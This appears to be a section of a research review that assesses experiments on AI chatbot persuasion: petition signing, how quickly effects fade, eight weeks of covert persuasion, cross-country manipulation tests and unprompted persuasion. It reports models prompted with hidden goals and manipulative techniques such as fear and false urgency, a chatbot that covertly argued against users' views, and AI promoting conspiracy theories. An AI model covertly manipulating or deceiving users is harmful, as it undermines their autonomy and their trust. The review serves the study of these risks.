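Almost every estimate so far is based on what people in a paid online study said about a policy or claim just after talking to a chatbot. A campaign may care more about whether people donate or vote, or what they still believe on polling day. There is now some evidence that a change to a model doesn't affect all these outcomes in proportion, so the ranking of changes by their effect may differ from one outcome to another.

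### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and farm animals. A signature counted only if the person opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, and submitted them. Compared with neutral conversations, persuasive ones raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in a second experiment in March 2026.

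Attribution depends more on which versions did best. The first experiment crossed five models with three kinds of prompt, for 15 conditions, and the second compared eight prompts. Across conditions, the effect on support for the petition correlated only weakly with the effect on signing, at 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

These correlations rest on very few conditions. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* conditions is

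tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3)),

where artanh stretches the scale so that the errors are roughly normal, and tanh converts the result back. This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight prompts, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. Chance errors pull a correlation towards zero as well. Each of the 15 conditions had only about 430 people, so its signing rate was uncertain by up to 5 points either way.

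The results for the information prompt are more informative because they pool many more people. In the first experiment, the prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was among the best prompts for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the other seven. That gap has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so the prompt's last place may be partly due to chance. Still, its advantage in changing opinions did not carry over to signing in either experiment.

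The most effective prompt for signing let the model combine all the strategies (23.7 points). The second most effective helped people plan when, where and how they would act (21.2 points). All eight prompts clearly increased signing, but some had no significant effect on opinions, so the choice of strategy mattered less for signing than for opinions.

One possible reason is that the conversations affected opinions and signing in different groups of people. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. People who already agree may need a push to act rather than more evidence.

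Information may still help if it concerns the action itself. In their contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 explain what donations to Save the Children achieve. People gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group, while professional canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence. But they gave the AI only one prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from this kind of information.

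An AI can also change people's beliefs without much changing what they pass on to others. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for or against conspiracy theories, and it changed participants' beliefs in both directions. Arguing against a theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, but arguing for one had little effect on them.

None of these experiments varied model size, persuasion training or reward-model selection. The reward model in the *Science* study learned to predict changes in opinion, and the replies it scores highest may not increase signatures. Researchers could train another reward model on signing data, but they would have to test it separately.

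### What remains after months

A month after Study 1 of the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, gives the share remaining after a month as roughly one-third. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes a higher figure for Britain, around half, from David Rand, a senior author of both studies.

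The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, 2,782 of the listeners rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, but the AI's lead over humans remained when they checked whether it depended on which listeners had returned.

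Persuasive effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60% of what remained every month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. This is a rough inference because it compares one-month and ten-month figures from different models, issues and people.

Fading also shrinks the differences between versions of a model. If the effects of versions A and B both fall to a share *f* of their original size, the difference becomes

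*f* × (*E*A − *E*B).

With *f* at 0.14, the 3.50-point gap between the two releases of GPT-4o would shrink to about half a point. An initial difference of 2 points would shrink to 0.28, and detecting the smaller difference would take about 47,000 people per group instead of 920.

The ranking of versions could also change if their effects fade at different rates. A version that moves opinion by 10 points and keeps 30% of that effect ends up behind one that moves it by 8 points and keeps 40%. The follow-up figures are for GPT-4o in one study and several models pooled in the other, so they can't be used to tell whether particular training or design choices produce longer-lasting effects.

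Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory.

Effects on actions may fade as well. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Paid conversations and ordinary ones

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to someone about an assigned issue and received money for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural setting. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

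- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

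The experiment is strong evidence that this form of covert persuasion did little, but the persuasion was hidden and occasional, whereas in the other treatment it was open and concentrated. Lack of exposure could explain the small effect, because the average would also have been about 0.036 standard deviations if a tenth of the users had ended up in something like a full persuasive conversation and the rest had heard no argument. The same average could arise if everyone heard some argument but it was much less persuasive.

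Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish the same two steps, which they call receiving a message and accepting it. For a whole population,

average shift = share of people reached × effect on those reached.

Reaching more people can increase a campaign's effect more than making its chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument in both of their 2026 papers, noting that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. Suppose a campaign reaches 1% of voters and moves each of them by 10 points, for an average shift of 0.1 points across all voters. Adding the 2.32 points that reward-model selection gave the Llama models would raise the average to about 0.12. Reaching 3% of voters with the original chatbot would raise it to 0.3.

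Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this view. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no real-world evidence of AI persuasion to match the strong experimental results. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three China-linked networks of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. But these networks differ from chatbots, which people choose to talk to, and an academic quoted by CNA warns that some operations may have gone unnoticed.

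The main reply is that some developers already have an audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A small change to one of these chatbots could matter more than a large change to a campaign's chatbot that few people use. The covert experiment limits this reply, since its participants had a chatbot for eight weeks and their views still barely moved.

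Changes to a model can also affect how much people use it. In the four-week trial of steering vectors, people found the friendlier versions more engaging. If a trait like friendliness makes people talk to a chatbot more often, it could increase the chatbot's total influence without making any single conversation more persuasive, and an experiment that pays everyone to have one conversation would not detect that increase.

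Paid experiments remain useful for comparing two versions of a model because they hold exposure roughly equal. They show which version is more persuasive once a conversation has started, but not how many such conversations would happen.

### Other countries, subjects and starting opinions

Most of the evidence on how training and design affect a model's persuasiveness comes from British adults discussing British policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could influence people's views on a public policy or their choice between two investment funds or two food supplements.

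One prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another gave it the same kind of goal without asking for manipulation, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards arguing for the same side. The table shows the statistically clear results, with all countries combined.

| Subject | AI compared with cards | Manipulative prompt compared with the other |
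|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their views and were willing to sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their preferences and invested bonus money | More people strengthened their preferences |
| Health | More reversals, but only with the manipulative prompt | More reversals |

On health, the AI without the manipulative prompt strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. So the differences between topics depend on the comparison material as well as on the AI.

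The results by country need even more care. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one place may not hold in another. But these comparisons used how often people changed their views or acted, without subtracting the rate among people who read the cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions whoever argued for them, outcomes would differ even if the AI had the same effect everywhere. The policies also differed between countries. Good evidence that a change to the model works differently in India would require comparing the gap between two versions of the model there with the same gap elsewhere.

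Within one country, the ranking of models may depend on the listener's starting opinion. In their November 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues always had the model argue against the person's existing view. Among people who opposed a policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2% and GPT-5 won over 20.9%, after subtracting the control group's rate. Among supporters, the two models were nearly equal, at 11.8% and 11.9%. These estimates are uncertain by several points, so the change in ranking could be due to chance. All four models won over a larger share of opponents than of supporters, but the researchers could not randomise people's prior views, so this may reflect the people, the models or the two policies.

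In the contest with human experts, the AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who largely agreed (3.7 points at the 75th), perhaps because those who agreed had less room to move. These results support a general advantage over human persuaders, but they don't show that a particular change to the model increases persuasiveness equally in every group.

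### What a model can do and what it does unprompted

These experiments measure a model's ability to persuade, because researchers tell it what to argue. They don't measure its tendency to persuade, which is how often it tries to influence people without being told to. A change to the model's training or design could affect either one without affecting the other.

In the policy conversations of Google DeepMind's study, the manipulative prompt raised the share of replies with at least one manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but there was no clear difference in people's opinions or actions between the two prompts. The prompts differed in whether they forbade deception, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the techniques. Within the conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, and disparaging other groups with more, but these correlations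 don't establish that the techniques caused the differences.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion that no one had asked for. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and artificial users, based on questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Some conversations included an instruction to be persuasive, but most of the analysis concerned those without one. In those, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique.

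The figure sounds alarming mainly because the list of 40 techniques is so broad. It includes logical argument, which appeared in 69% of replies, and encouragement. A chatbot that explains its answer will nearly always use at least one technique, and 63% of human replies on Reddit did too. Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure anyone's opinions, and they warn that a technique's presence doesn't make a message persuasive.

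Their comparison of prompts is more useful. When told to persuade, the models used logical argument somewhat more often and selective framing much more often, while the share of replies that invited reflection fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. We can therefore learn little about the style of everyday answers from experiments with persuasion prompts.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured whether conversations with models changed people's views. Models instructed to argue for a side moved people towards it. The same models without such instructions had no detectable effect, and the interval around the estimate excluded the smallest effect the researchers had registered as worth finding. This is good evidence against a large unprompted effect in those conversations, though a different model or topic could give another result.

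How a product tends to answer can also change within weeks. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT in 167 users' own accounts. A week after the US midterms, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to requests for voting advice, up from 2 of 576 before the election. Before the vote, 78% of its answers cited an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in; none did afterwards. OpenAI may have changed the product's settings, but the auditors had also changed their questions to the past tense, so the cause is uncertain.

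GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows what it was willing to do under that prompt but not how persuasive it would be if someone removed its safeguards.

### Which estimates come from older models

The three experiments in the *Science* paper ended in May 2025, and their newest models were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o. The main estimates for model size, fine-tuning on successful conversations and reward-model selection still come from models of that age or older. The trial of steering vectors used a Llama model from 2024. By November 2026, the auditors of ChatGPT were using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 to grade answers, but none of the estimates of how training and design changes affect persuasiveness comes from models that recent.

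Researchers have tested a few of the findings again on newer models.

| Finding | Newer models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt beats a plain prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Grok 4 | No overall gain, with a clear loss for GPT |
| Information prompt beats other strategies for changing opinions | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 | Still among the best |
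| Conversations with more claims persuade more | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 | Association still holds |

The first two rows don't necessarily conflict, because their comparison prompts differed. The petition experiments compared the information prompt with random prompts or strategies designed to get people to act. That prompt could change opinions more than those did and still do no better than a plain request to persuade. The two rows also have only some models in common, and the petition results are averages that could hide a loss for GPT.

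The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues tested personalisation less directly. It used GPT-5.4 but a different kind of personalisation from the *Science* study, so it does not replace that study's estimate.

The effect of reward-model selection is the most important of the older estimates to repeat, because this method gave the clearest gain from deliberate persuasion training. If newer models gain as little from it as the commercial ones did (0.63 points), a convincing test would need about 18,500 people, compared with about 1,840 for a gain of 2 points.
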